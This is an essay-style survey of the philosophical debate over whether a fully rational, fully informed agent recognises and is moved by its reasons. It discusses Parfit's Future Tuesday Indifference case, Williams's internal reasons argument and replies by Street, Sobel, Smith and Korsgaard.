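# Do full rationality and full information guarantee that an agent recognises its reasons?

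## The question and its terms

Philosophers who study practical reason ask what people have reason to do, and how thinking about it can lead them to do it. One of their older disputes is whether an idealised agent, which knows every relevant fact and never makes an error in reasoning, would thereby see what it has reason to do, and whether it would then be moved to act. Humeans, named after the philosopher David Hume, hold that reasons depend on what an agent already cares about, so knowledge and logic alone don't determine what it ends up motivated to do. Rationalists think that full rationality is enough, whatever the agent cared about at the start. Others hold that seeing reasons takes a further ability, which a careful and well-informed reasoner might lack.

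### A man indifferent to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he is indifferent to pains and pleasures on future Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he cares about what he is feeling as much as anyone would. But if he has to choose in advance between a very painful operation on Tuesday and a much less painful one on Wednesday, he chooses the one on Tuesday.

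Parfit rules out the obvious explanations for the man's choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt much more, and he agrees that the person suffering on Tuesday will be just as much him. He knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. He has no other belief that might justify the choice, such as one about penance or toughening himself up. His indifference is "a bare fact". His planning is sound too, since Tuesday is the right day to pick given what he cares about. What, if anything, is he missing?

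Parfit answers that the man prefers agony simply because it will fall on a Tuesday, and that this is no reason to prefer it. He writes, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational." By "irrational" he means open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. Hume's followers deny that the man's preference is open to such criticism. A desire can't be true or false, and on their view it is unreasonable only when it rests on an error of belief or theoretical reasoning. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, recalls Hume's notorious remark that reason does not forbid preferring the whole world's destruction to a scratch on one's finger.

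The case is bizarre, and Parfit expected readers to object that nobody can usefully judge it. He therefore set it beside a very common attitude, caring more about the near future than the far. He also imagined a man with a cruder form of this attitude, who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months, because at half weight the three weeks count as only one and a half. In an interview, Parfit (1995) said that postponing an ordeal will not make it any less painful, or any less ours, when it comes.

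What the story can test depends partly on what happens at midnight on Monday. Sharon Street, who has defended the Tuesday man, distinguishes different readings of the case. On one of them, his preferences flip as Tuesday begins and he bitterly regrets the booking. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) follows her in noting that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict, with the earlier ones trying to shift the agony onto the Tuesday ones. A reader might then think the fault lies in this conflict and not in the indifference itself. Chappell's version addresses this by stipulating that the man already knows he will regret the booking and doesn't care about that either.

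The other detail, that the man makes no error in reasoning, is more troublesome. He may be making one by treating like cases differently, since he minds pain on six days of the week and pain on the seventh feels the same. As Chappell points out, a philosopher who thinks reasons rest on desires can require desires to cohere and avoid arbitrary distinctions, while still holding that no single desire is irrational in itself. But the man could easily meet that requirement by ceasing to care about future agony on *any* day. Chappell thinks this would compound the mistake, yet a requirement of coherence alone doesn't seem to rule it out.

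An agent whose indifference is consistent is therefore a clearer test than the Tuesday man. Parfit's *Rationality and Reasons* describes a more realistic agent, a smoker who does not care about her further future and still would not care after thinking it through with all the facts. Her indifference does not depend on the day of the week, so she cannot be called irrational on that ground.

### Reasons, rationality and information

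A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, whether or not it moves anyone. A *motivating reason* is a consideration in light of which an agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. Her motivating reason then does not favour the tax, although there is still a normative reason for it.

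What an agent has reason to do and what it is rational for it to do can also differ because of ignorance. In an example of Parfit's, a hotel guest falsely believes that the building is on fire and jumps into the canal. Given what he believes, jumping may be the rational thing to do, but he has no normative reason to jump. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, he has a normative reason to stay put, but he cannot act on it because he does not know about the ice. Parfit concludes that reasons depend on the facts, whereas rationality depends on beliefs, and that what an agent has most reason to do and what it is rational for it to do coincide once the agent knows the relevant facts. Philosophers therefore consider a fully informed agent to rule out mistakes like the guest's. The Tuesday man knows all the relevant facts and still acts against his reasons.

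He may lack *normative recognition*, which means seeing that a known fact counts for or against an action or attitude. In his case, the known fact is that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, and normative recognition would be seeing that this counts against booking it. A large part of the dispute is whether anyone who knows such a fact must also see what it counts for or against.

"Rational" is ambiguous in this question. *Procedural rationality* is reasoning without error from whatever beliefs and aims one has: keeping them coherent, finding the means to one's ends, imagining outcomes vividly. *Substantive rationality* is responding well to the reasons there are, which may include having the right aims. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, draw a similar line between substantive rationality and structural rationality, which is coherence among one's attitudes and so only one part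 of procedural rationality as defined here. They describe a woman, Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. Counting gives her no great pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose and keeps her from better things, so she has no good reason to do it. She also knows that she must keep track of her running total, but can't be bothered to. This is a different kind of fault, because she fails to intend the means to her own end. Keeping a tally would correct that fault, but she would still have no good reason to count the grass.

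Whether sound procedure can also correct an agent's *final goals*, the things it pursues for their own sake and not as a means to something else, is exactly what Humeans and rationalists disagree about. (A close relative of the question is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.)

Substantive rationality is a matter of responding to reasons, and on Fogal and Worsnip's account it requires more than coherence but not omniscience. Suppose a man orders a gin and tonic, and the barman hands him a glass of petrol that looks and smells like one. He has a strong reason not to drink it, but Fogal and Worsnip deny that he is irrational in any ordinary sense if he does, because he could not have known. They regard a definition of rationality that requires responding to every reason the facts provide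 as a stipulation that departs from the ordinary concept.

Their point concerns ignorance of ordinary facts, which full information removes. But there is a similar choice about what "substantively rational" means for a fully informed agent. It could mean that the agent *succeeds* in recognising all of its reasons, or that it has a *fallible competence*, an ability that tends to get things right in suitable conditions but can be absent, damaged or mistaken. Good eyesight is a competence of this kind, since people who have it sometimes misread signs.

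*Full information* normally means knowledge of all the relevant non-normative facts, such as what will happen, how it will feel and who wants what. It leaves out normative facts, if there are any, such as the fact that the pain of the Tuesday operation counts against choosing it. Parfit draws the same boundary when he says that the rationality of a desire depends on the agent's non-normative beliefs. What he calls reductive theories draw it differently. They hold that the fact that someone has a reason to act is itself a psychological fact, for instance that the act might help to fulfil one of her present desires. If so, an agent who knew everything about its own psychology would already know the facts about its reasons, though perhaps without thinking of them as reasons. Parfit holds instead that normative facts are irreducible, in which case the agent could know all of those psychological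 facts without knowing the normative ones.

### The two Humean theories

Two doctrines are named after Hume, and confusing them leads to misunderstanding the debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons, *Reasons for Action* (2008), describes both and notes that scholars dispute whether Hume held either. The *Humean theory of reasons* holds that if there is a normative reason for someone to do something, she must have some desire that doing it would serve, and that desire is the source of the reason. Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, states it a little more broadly: every reason an agent has must be explained by some psychological state of the agent, such as a desire. The *Humean theory of motivation* holds that beliefs alone never move people to act, and that a desire is always necessary.

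Someone can hold the theory of motivation and reject the theory of reasons. They would say that the smoker has a strong reason to quit but no desire that could get her to act on it. The opposite combination is also coherent. On that view, every reason traces back to a desire, but people are sometimes moved by a belief without a desire, and may then be moved to do things they have no reason to do. People often hold the two theories together because of an argument, usually credited to Bernard Williams, that links an agent's reasons to what could motivate the agent.

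Williams also gave the debate the term *motivational set*, for everything that can move an agent: desires, loyalties, projects, and patterns of emotion and evaluation. *Reasons internalism* is the view that an agent has a reason only if sound deliberation from its motivational set could motivate it to act on that reason. *Reasons externalism* is the view that an agent can have a reason without meeting this condition. An externalist can therefore hold that the smoker has a reason to quit even if no argument from anything she cares about would motivate her to do so. An internalist has to deny that she has this reason, or else find something in her motivational set from which sound deliberation could motivate her to quit.

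### Recognition and motivation

The question whether full rationality and full information are enough runs together two claims, and each of them needs a name.

*Recognition:* if an agent is fully rational and fully informed, it recognises every reason it has.

*Motivation:* if an agent recognises a reason to act, it is moved, at least to some degree, to act on it.

The words "at least to some degree" make Motivation compatible with the plain fact that people sometimes fail to do what they think they ought to do. A recognised reason can motivate an agent and still be outweighed by a stronger motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006) entry on moral motivation describes an everyday pattern in which normative judgements *typically* have some motivating force. Motivation is a stronger claim, because it allows no exceptions. It closely resembles *judgement internalism*, the view that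 sincerely judging that one ought to act necessarily brings some motivation to do so. The main difference is that judgement internalism also covers mistaken judgements, whereas Motivation covers only the recognition of reasons that exist.

Together, Recognition and Motivation imply that a fully rational and informed agent is moved by every reason it has to act, which neither claim implies alone. Write I for "the agent is fully rational and informed", R for "it has a reason to act", S for "it sees that reason" and M for "it is moved". Recognition is then (I and R) → S and Motivation is S → M, so (I and R) → M. Many philosophers accept some version of this conclusion, which they can do without accepting either claim. Anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of the claims, but need not reject both.

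Suppose that Recognition holds and Motivation fails. An ideal version of the Tuesday man would then say, correctly and sincerely, that the agony counts against the booking, but feel no inclination to choose Wednesday. Real examples of this are harder to find than they seem. Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, describes someone who believes there is a decisive reason to skip Sunday's concert, because he has to prepare for a meeting he is chairing on Monday, but decides to go anyway. This is weakness of will, and it shows that an agent can decide against a reason he takes to be decisive. But he may still feel some inclination to stay at home. A counterexample to Motivation would need someone who recognises the reason and feels no inclination to act on it.

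Now suppose that Motivation holds and Recognition fails. Every reason the agent sees moves it, but it does not see some of its reasons, although it knows all the facts and makes no slip. Parfit's hedonist may be like this. Tuesday's pain never strikes him as a consideration against the operation, but if it did, he would perhaps cancel at once.

An agent can also respond to a reason in a way that depends on neither claim. Cullity discusses cases modelled on Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim hide from slave-hunters. Jim's humanity counts decisively in favour of helping him. The person in the case falsely believes that he has decisive reasons *not* to help, but he helps anyway, in a way that responds to the facts that are good reasons. Cullity grants that something is wrong with how such a person deliberates and acts, but he thinks something is arguably also importantly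 right, and that it might deserve to count as a kind of rationality. Whether or not it does, Huck is moved by a reason that he does not judge to be one, and an observer who saw only his behaviour could easily conclude, wrongly, that he recognised it as a reason.

### Where the dispute is sharpest

Recognition could be a bold claim or a trivial one, depending on what "fully rational" and "fully informed" mean. Each term has two senses, which gives four combinations.

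| | The agent knows all non-normative facts | The agent knows all facts, normative ones included |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedural rationality** | Open. Does flawless reasoning from these facts reveal every reason? | Recognition holds by stipulation. |
| **Substantive rationality** | Recognition holds by definition if "rational" means success in responding to reasons. It does not if "rational" means a fallible competence. | Recognition holds by stipulation, whatever "rational" means. |

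Recognition follows trivially if the agent's information includes the normative facts in the right-hand column. To know, as a fact about one's reasons, that Tuesday's pain counts against the booking is to recognise the reason. Anyone who includes such facts in what the agent knows has therefore assumed Recognition, and must still explain how the agent could have learned them. Motivation does not follow even then, since someone might have a complete and accurate list of his reasons and not be moved by it.

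Substantive rationality can also make Recognition trivially true. One popular thesis is that someone who has a reason to do something will be motivated to do it if she is fully rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, on the most trivial reading, "fully rational" means motivated by all one's reasons. The thesis then cannot be false, and it puts no limit on what could be a reason. Recognition is trivial in the same way if "fully rational" means that the agent misses none of its reasons. But if rationality is a real psychological capacity that someone could describe without first listing the reasons it is supposed to detect, Recognition is a substantial claim. If that capacity is fallible, an agent could have it in good order and still miss a reason on some occasion.

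The remaining case combines procedural rationality with non-normative facts, and it includes the Tuesday man and the smoker. Here neither the facts nor the definition of rationality specifies the agent's reasons, so if the agent recognises them all, something about reasoning must explain how. Philosophers disagree about whether anything does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Smith is optimistic that fully informed agents who resolved the conflicts among their desires would all converge on the same desires, whatever desires they started with. Richard Joyce replies that the desires they end up with depend on the ones they started with. If Smith is right, the smoker's indifference should not survive this process, contrary to what Parfit supposes about her, but it might well survive if Joyce is right.

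A Humean can accept Recognition and still disagree with the rationalist about which reasons the Tuesday man has. On Parfit's account of desire-based theories of reasons, the only desires that count are those the agent has now or would now have after informed deliberation. The man will hate the pain when Tuesday comes, but on these theories that gives him no reason now, so he may not be failing to recognise any reason. The table gives the usual answers for an agent that is procedurally rational and knows all the non-normative facts, though individual philosophers depart from them.

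| | Does the agent recognise every reason it has? | Does recognising a reason move it? | What is the Tuesday man missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humean** | Generally yes, because its reasons depend on what it already cares about. | Yes, where a desire is already there to do the moving. A belief alone would not. | Nothing, unless his other desires give him a reason to avoid the pain. |
| **Rationalist** | Yes, whatever it cared about at the start. | Yes, in so far as it is rational. | Something that full rationality would supply. |
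| **Defender of a fallible ability** | Not necessarily. It may lack the ability to see some reasons, or the ability may fail. | Open. Seeing a reason and being moved by it may need separate abilities. | Possibly the ability to see that Tuesday's pain counts. |

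## The Humean view: reasons depend on what the agent already cares about

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that preferences as such are not contrary to reason, because a desire, unlike a belief, does not represent the world as being a certain way and so cannot be inaccurate. Besides the case of the scratched finger, he described a man who chooses his own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort, and another who prefers what he acknowledges to be the lesser of two goods. Hume accepted that neither man need be making a mistake of reason.

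A desire can still rest on a mistake, and Smith explains in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics* how Hume could allow for this. If a woman wants to turn left because she thinks the station is that way, her desire includes that belief, and there can be reasons for or against the belief. But if she wants to turn left at every corner for its own sake, her desire includes no belief about what turning left will achieve, so on Hume's view there are no reasons for or against having the desire.

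### From desires to deliberation

That explains when reason can criticise a desire, but not what it is for someone to have a reason to act. The British philosopher Bernard Williams addressed this second question in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He began with the simplest possible answer, that a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve one of her desires. He called this the "sub-Humean model" because Hume's own views were more complex. Williams thought the model was too simple.

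The petrol example that Fogal and Worsnip use comes from Williams, who used it to show what is wrong with the model. A man mistakes petrol for gin and wants to drink it, so on the model he has a reason to drink it. Williams saw some case for accepting this, since if the man does drink, we explain his action just as we would if the bottle had held gin. But he rejected it because such a theory would deal only with explaining what people do and not with their rationality. He held instead that a desire gives no reason if it exists only because of a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the act would serve it. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle exists only because he falsely believes it is gin. He also wants gin, but he is wrong to think that drinking the petrol would satisfy that desire.

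So people can be mistaken about their own reasons. The man thinks he has a reason to drink, but he doesn't. He also has a reason *not* to drink, though he doesn't know it, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* points out, he would be motivated to put the glass down if he realised what was in it. Someone can also miss a reason because she is unaware of something she wants. But Williams cautioned that an unconscious desire may explain what she does, perhaps through some private symbolism, without giving her a reason to do it.

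His other change was to widen the motivational set beyond desires in the ordinary sense to include loyalties and projects, none of which has to be selfish. Even so, the theory can sound self-absorbed. Someone who helps a stranger because every human being deserves equal consideration isn't thinking about her own motivations, and it would be a little repellent if she were. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, answers that she doesn't need to think about them, because what makes it true that she has the reason is different from how the reason appears to her when she deliberates. He compares this with eyesight, which requires eyes even though they don't appear in our own field of vision.

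Williams also understood deliberation broadly. Besides finding means to ends, it includes working out how to fit several aims together, for instance by doing one thing before another, and deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more. It also includes settling what would count as achieving a vague aim, as when someone who wants an entertaining evening works out what would make for one. In these ways people discover reasons they had not noticed. They can also lose motivations, as when a man favours some development only because he has never properly imagined what it would be like, and stops wanting it once he does. Imagination can create new desires too.

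Williams thought that there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, and that a good theory of practical reasoning should preserve this vagueness. A Humean can therefore hope that the Tuesday man would change his mind if he imagined the operation vividly enough, but she can't say that he *must*. Williams discussed someone who needs medicine and persistently denies any interest in his health. We may tell him that he has a reason to take it, thinking that at some level he must want to be well. But Williams accepted that the man has no reason to take the medicine if he really has no such interest, if his indifference rests on no false belief, and if no deliberation from his other motivations would lead him to one. He added that we can seldom know all that about anyone.

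### The argument against external reasons

Williams's main argument is that *internal* reasons are the only reasons there are. He took his example from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivational set would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. Learning this would not make his family withdraw their claim, because they think he has a reason to enlist whatever he cares about. In outline, Williams argued as follows.

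1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain his action.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he intentionally does. An external reason would exist whatever his motivations were, so its mere existence cannot explain his enlisting.
3. His *believing* that the family tradition is a reason to enlist could explain it. But anyone who believes this has some motivation to enlist, so in coming to believe it Owen would acquire a motivation that he now lacks.
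4. Moving rhetoric might give him both the belief and the motivation, but that is not enough for a defender of external reasons. Owen has to acquire them by considering the matter correctly. The family's claim therefore implies that if he deliberated rationally he would come to be motivated to enlist, whatever he cared about to begin with.
5. Rational deliberation can reach a new motivation only from motivations that the agent already has. (This is the premise that critics attack.)
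6. No such deliberation leads from Owen's motivations to enlisting. If it did, he would have an internal reason to enlist.
7. So the family's claim is false, and so is any other claim that someone has an external reason.

Williams put the conclusion a little more cautiously, saying that such claims are false, or incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. He thought we can still correctly call people cruel, selfish or imprudent when they lack the motivations we would like them to have. But he objected to the further charge that they are irrational, which he called "bluff".

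Williams did little to defend the fifth premise. He said he saw no reason to suppose that a motivation could be rationally reached in any other way, and thought the burden of proof lay with his opponents. Christine Korsgaard and John McDowell have taken up that burden. Korsgaard argues that if the standards of good deliberation are demanding enough, it may not matter which motivations an agent starts from. McDowell argues that someone can come to see a reason without having deliberated his way to it.

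The first premise gives Williams's argument less support than he thought. David Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, asks in what sense it must be "possible" to act for a reason. Brain surgery could give a woman an interest in counting blades of grass that she now lacks, so in the loosest sense it is possible for her to count them for some reason or other, and on that reading the premise rules out almost nothing. We could tighten it to mean that she must be able to come to act for the reason by sound deliberation from her actual motivations, but then the premise is the same as Williams's conclusion. Sobel's objection is especially telling because he does not object to basing reasons on an agent's motivations. He thinks the best theory of that kind should do without this argument.

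In *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009), Stephen Finlay argues that most readers have misunderstood Williams's argument. He reads Williams as analysing what the word "reason" means, and denies that the argument rests on the familiar idea that reasons must be able to motivate. On this reading, to believe that a fact is a reason for you to act is just to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. The Wingraves' claim is then about what Owen would do after sound deliberation and why, and it is plainly untrue.

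Finlay's version makes deliberation part of the analysis of what a reason is, so it doesn't have to derive a conclusion about deliberation from the possibility of acting for a reason. But an opponent can reject the analysis. Parfit holds that the concept of a reason can't be defined in other terms. Anyone who agrees with him will say that Williams, as Finlay reads him, has described a different concept, and that the Wingraves weren't predicting anything about Owen.

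### What the view guarantees and what it leaves open

If Williams was right, a fully rational and fully informed agent will recognise its reasons. Its only reasons are those that sound deliberation would lead it to, and an agent that has deliberated soundly and completely, with all the facts, including those about its own motivations, will have reached all of them. This follows from what the Humean takes reasons to be, so the agent needs no special power to detect them.

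This guarantee doesn't extend to real people. Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, describes a "bad deliberator" who can't imagine how his actions affect others. If he could, he would want to behave differently. But no reasoning he is now capable of will lead him to want this, and only something like therapy might. If his reasons depend on deliberation he could actually carry out, he has no reason to change. If they depend on what he would want with his imagination repaired, he has a reason but can't find it. Lillehammer thinks a wise internalist will choose the second option, as Smith does. The guarantee then still holds for an ideal agent, whose imagination works.

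He then asks what makes deliberation sound. If the agent's own desires determine this, someone who wants to reason by an inconsistent principle will count as reasoning well. If they don't, there are ways in which everyone ought to deliberate, whatever they want. Since deliberating is something people do, this seems to give them a reason to act that doesn't depend on their desires, and Humeans deny that such reasons exist.

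Williams explained why soundness requires true beliefs, but not prudence or morality, by claiming that every rational agent has a general interest in being correctly informed. As Sobel remarks, wanting something doesn't make it part of good reasoning. Even if every rational agent wanted to look at great paintings, sound deliberation wouldn't require looking at them. A Humean does better to admit that the standards of deliberation are the same for everyone and don't depend on anyone's desires. She can add that they determine what counts as deliberating well without giving anyone a reason to care about a particular thing. It is doubtful that this fully answers Lillehammer, but it preserves the claim most Humeans wanted to defend, that no final goal is compulsory.

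The Humean view leaves open what agents have reason to do. If two agents have the same facts and reason flawlessly in the same way, their conclusions can differ only because they cared about different things at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a bank robber who says that he doesn't care about anything he would achieve by not robbing banks. He is probably wrong about himself. Most robbers want to be loved and admired and to belong to a society, and good deliberation could lead them from those wants to a reason to stop. But a robber who had no such wants would have no reason to stop, and he need not have made any error.

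Williams's theory does not entail that there could be such a robber. He acknowledged that if Kant was right that the demands of morality follow from any motivational set, then everyone has an internal reason to be moral. He called this a limiting case of his view. A Humean who wants to conclude that two flawless agents may have nothing in common must add that no motivation follows from every possible starting point. Williams believed this, but his argument about Owen Wingrave doesn't establish it.

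Sharon Street accepts the conclusion in its strongest form. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with very strange but perfectly coherent values who make no mistakes about the facts. One example, taken from Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula whose only aim is to maximise the suffering of others. On Street's theory, what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from his own values, so this Caligula has most reason to torture people. She doesn't try to avoid this result by finding a hidden conflict in his values. She thinks philosophers are too confident about such characters because they imagine them as ordinary humans with one odd trait. In her view, a person who really was like this would be more alien than we suppose, and recognising that should weaken our feeling that he must be missing something.

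Mark Schroeder has tried to avoid the conclusion without giving up desires as the source of reasons. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) he asks how a Humean could explain why Katie's need for help is a reason for Ryan to help her, whatever Ryan is like. His theory is that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps to explain why doing it would promote at least one of her desires. On his account, an act promotes a desire if it makes the desire more likely to be satisfied than doing nothing would. Schroeder relies on this test being very undemanding. Suppose that, for *every* desire a person could have, some fact helps to explain why a certain act would promote it. Then anyone who has any desire at all has a reason to do that act, and the reason still depends on their desires, whatever those are.

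An obvious worry is that reasons this easy to come by will be weak. If helping Katie makes it only slightly more likely that Ryan will get something he wants, his reason to help seems too weak for the importance of her need. Schroeder answers that a reason's weight depends on what there is reason to take seriously in deliberation, and is not proportional to the strength of the desire behind it or to how much the act promotes that desire. His answer therefore depends heavily on this further account of weight, and Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, says he has found grounds for resisting Schroeder's claim that it gives everyone strong reasons to be moral. Schroeder's strategy also requires the act to serve practically any desire, and it is hard to be sure that helping Katie would do this for Street's Caligula. Even if it did, he would have plenty of reasons not to help her.

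### Parfit's agony argument

Many Humeans are willing to say that some people have no reason to be moral. Parfit therefore chose a case in which that answer is much harder to give. He argued that everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony, that desire-based theories imply that some people might not, and that these theories are therefore false. He called the argument decisive. (Philosophers usually call desire-based theories *subjectivism*.)

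Parfit asks us to imagine knowing that some future event will put us in agony and, even after ideal deliberation, having no desire to avoid it. Someone might object that a sensation wouldn't be agony unless we strongly wanted it to stop. Parfit agrees that we will want it to stop *when we feel it*. He thinks that a sensation is painful only because the person having it dislikes it, and that nobody has a reason to like or dislike a sensation as such. But someone can know that he will hate being in hell and still not care about it today. If only his present desires count, as Parfit takes these theories to hold, he has no reason to avoid hell. The Tuesday man is a special case, since he lacks this concern only about one day of the week.

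The blog post *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010) calls this argument persuasive but more ambitious than it needs to be, since it would also refute nihilists, who think that nobody has a reason to do anything. A more modest argument would look at what subjectivism positively recommends. In the post's example, Bob is wondering whether to torture a puppy. If torturing it would satisfy one of his desires and nothing else he cares about counts against it, a desire-based theory implies that he has most reason to do it. To reject this, we only have to deny that Bob's desire justifies torture. That seems easier than showing that an indifferent man has a reason to care about his own future. The modest argument also challenges Street's answer about Caligula, which Parfit's version doesn't address.

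### How Humeans reply

Street replies by describing the Tuesday man in more detail. In one version of her case, described in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, a man called Indy goes through a regular psychological cycle, perhaps because of some peculiar evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might be from the heat of burning coals. He doesn't mind the pain beforehand or at the time, and he doesn't regret it afterwards. Described this way, he no longer seems irrational.

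But Indy may no longer be indifferent to agony either. Pain on Tuesday doesn't make him suffer as it would on Wednesday, so his choice looks like a sensible way of suffering less. If he were locked in a dungeon and lost track of time, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. To test whether he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays or just wants to suffer less, the blog post proposes offering him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday, produced by a machine that makes the experience as bad as it would be on any other day, and moderate suffering on the Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he wasn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

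I think the test succeeds against the detached version of the case, though it doesn't refute Street's theory. She can still say that someone with perfectly coherent values who picks the machine on Tuesday is making no mistake. But she then has to say this about a man who will really suffer, and comparing him to the monk doesn't help her. She concedes that her theory gives such a man no reason to choose otherwise, and her reply works only if we are willing to accept that.

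Sobel, by contrast, wants to show that the Tuesday man does have a reason to avoid the pain, and that desires can explain it. He and Parfit disagree partly about pleasure and pain themselves. Parfit says that disliking a sensation is different from desiring that it stop, so a desire-based theory can't appeal to the dislike. Sobel replies that dislikes may be one kind of desire. If so, they would be the kind best suited to giving reasons, because someone who dislikes what she is feeling knows exactly what that feeling is like.

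That accounts for present agony but not for future agony. Sobel admits that an accurate impression of what the agony will be like would remove indifference to it in most actual cases, but perhaps not in every possible one. He therefore adds a further requirement to ideal deliberation, the *Reasons Transfer Principle*: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help yourself get it. The man will hate the pain on Tuesday and so will have a reason then to escape it, which gives him a reason today to book the operation for Wednesday.

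Parfit would say that this is no longer a desire-based theory. He made a similar objection to Smith's earlier argument that indifference to Tuesdays draws an arbitrary distinction. Parfit argued that calling the distinction arbitrary assumes that a pain's being milder is a reason to care about it less, but its falling on a Tuesday is not. Subjectivists deny that there are such truths about what is worth caring about. Sobel answers that his principle makes no claim of this kind. It requires people to take account of whatever they will care about, without specifying what that should be. Other procedural requirements also restrict the results of deliberation. For example, subjectivists have always been free to require that preferences be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

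If Parfit still insists that the result isn't subjectivism, Sobel is prepared to give up the name. He has given up the idea that only present concerns matter, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his position as a temporally neutral subjectivism. A troubling consequence is that a man who knows he will become vicious and want to torture people seems to have a reason now to make torture easier for his later self. Sobel calls such cases difficult and sets them aside, though he points out that Parfit can't use them to limit the principle, since Parfit thinks that our future agony gives us reasons whatever we now think of the person we will become. The principle also covers only the agent's own future, so although it gives the Tuesday man a reason to spare himself, it gives Caligula no reason to spare anyone else.

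Smith has since offered a more ambitious argument, which starts from what being rational requires. A rational agent has the capacity to form beliefs on the basis of reasons and the capacity to realise its desires. These capacities can conflict, as in wishful thinking, where a desire interferes with forming beliefs properly. Smith argues that, to keep the two in harmony, a fully coherent mind would need a dominant desire not to interfere with their exercise, now or in the future, and another desire to help ensure that such capacities exist. Agony undermines both capacities, and Smith suggests that this may be what distinguishes it from mere pain. On this argument, every fully rational agent would want to avoid agony as a means to something it wants for its own sake.

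Smith concludes that Parfit overlooked a possibility, which is that a subjectivist can state her theory without mentioning any particular aim and then derive from it that everyone has a reason to avoid agony. Parfit himself allowed that there might be a few desires without which we could not be agents, and this leaves a small opening for such a derivation. But the derivation makes agony bad because of what it prevents us from doing, which is an odd explanation of why we want it to stop. It also doesn't cover severe pain that doesn't disable us, so the Tuesday man could remain indifferent to that pain.

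The larger concession is that flawless agents would share some of their most important final goals. Smith's coherent agent must care about everybody's capacities, so Caligula could not be fully coherent. Smith still explains reasons by what an agent would desire, but Hume's followers usually deny this conclusion. Smith acknowledges that he has not given all the arguments needed to make it convincing, and the step from caring about one's own capacities to caring about other people's needs the most support. Wishful thinking is a conflict within a single mind, and it is not obvious why resolving it should require an agent to care whether anyone else can think clearly.

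## The rationalist view: full rationality is enough

Williams's case against external reasons relied on the premise that deliberation produces new motivations only from existing ones. A rationalist can reject that premise, or accept it and argue that every rational agent already has the motivation that matters. Christine Korsgaard mainly took the second approach. In *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986), she argued that Williams's conclusion depends on a prior assumption that rational deliberation contains little.

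### Reasons move us in so far as we are rational

Korsgaard separates two doubts about practical reason. *Content scepticism* is doubt about whether reason by itself gives any guidance on what to choose. *Motivational scepticism* is doubt about whether reason by itself could get anyone to act. Hume and Williams seem to offer motivational scepticism as an independent argument that reason could not move us without a desire, whatever it might recommend. Korsgaard replies that this argument works only for someone who has already accepted content scepticism.

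Korsgaard agrees that reasons must be able to motivate, but her requirement, quoted in Russell's *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, is that they "must be capable of motivating rational persons". People are not always rational. Rage, grief or illness can stop a consideration from moving someone who would otherwise act on it, so that person's failure to respond does not show that they have no reason to act.

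This is true even of the reasons that Hume's followers accept. Suppose a woman wants to make peace with her brother, knows that an apology would do it, and is too angry to apologise. Hume would have to say that she doesn't really want peace, or that she wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks there is another possibility, which she calls "true irrationality", in which the woman has the aim and sees the means but isn't motivated to use it. We can even imagine a creature that always worked out how to get what it wanted and was never moved to do it. So being rational about means and ends takes both knowledge of what causes what and a disposition to respond to that knowledge.

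If Humeans credit rational agents with this disposition, Korsgaard can ask why those agents should not have others. Perhaps every rational being's motivational set includes a capacity to respond to principles whose authority doesn't depend on what the agent happens to want. Williams could rule this out only by showing that there are no such principles, and whether there are any is a question about content.

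That is an effective reply to Williams, but it doesn't show that any such principle exists, or what it would require of Owen Wingrave. It also bears on Motivation much more than on Recognition. Korsgaard claims that a rational person who recognises a reason will respond to it, which leaves open whether reasoning would lead her to recognise every reason she has.

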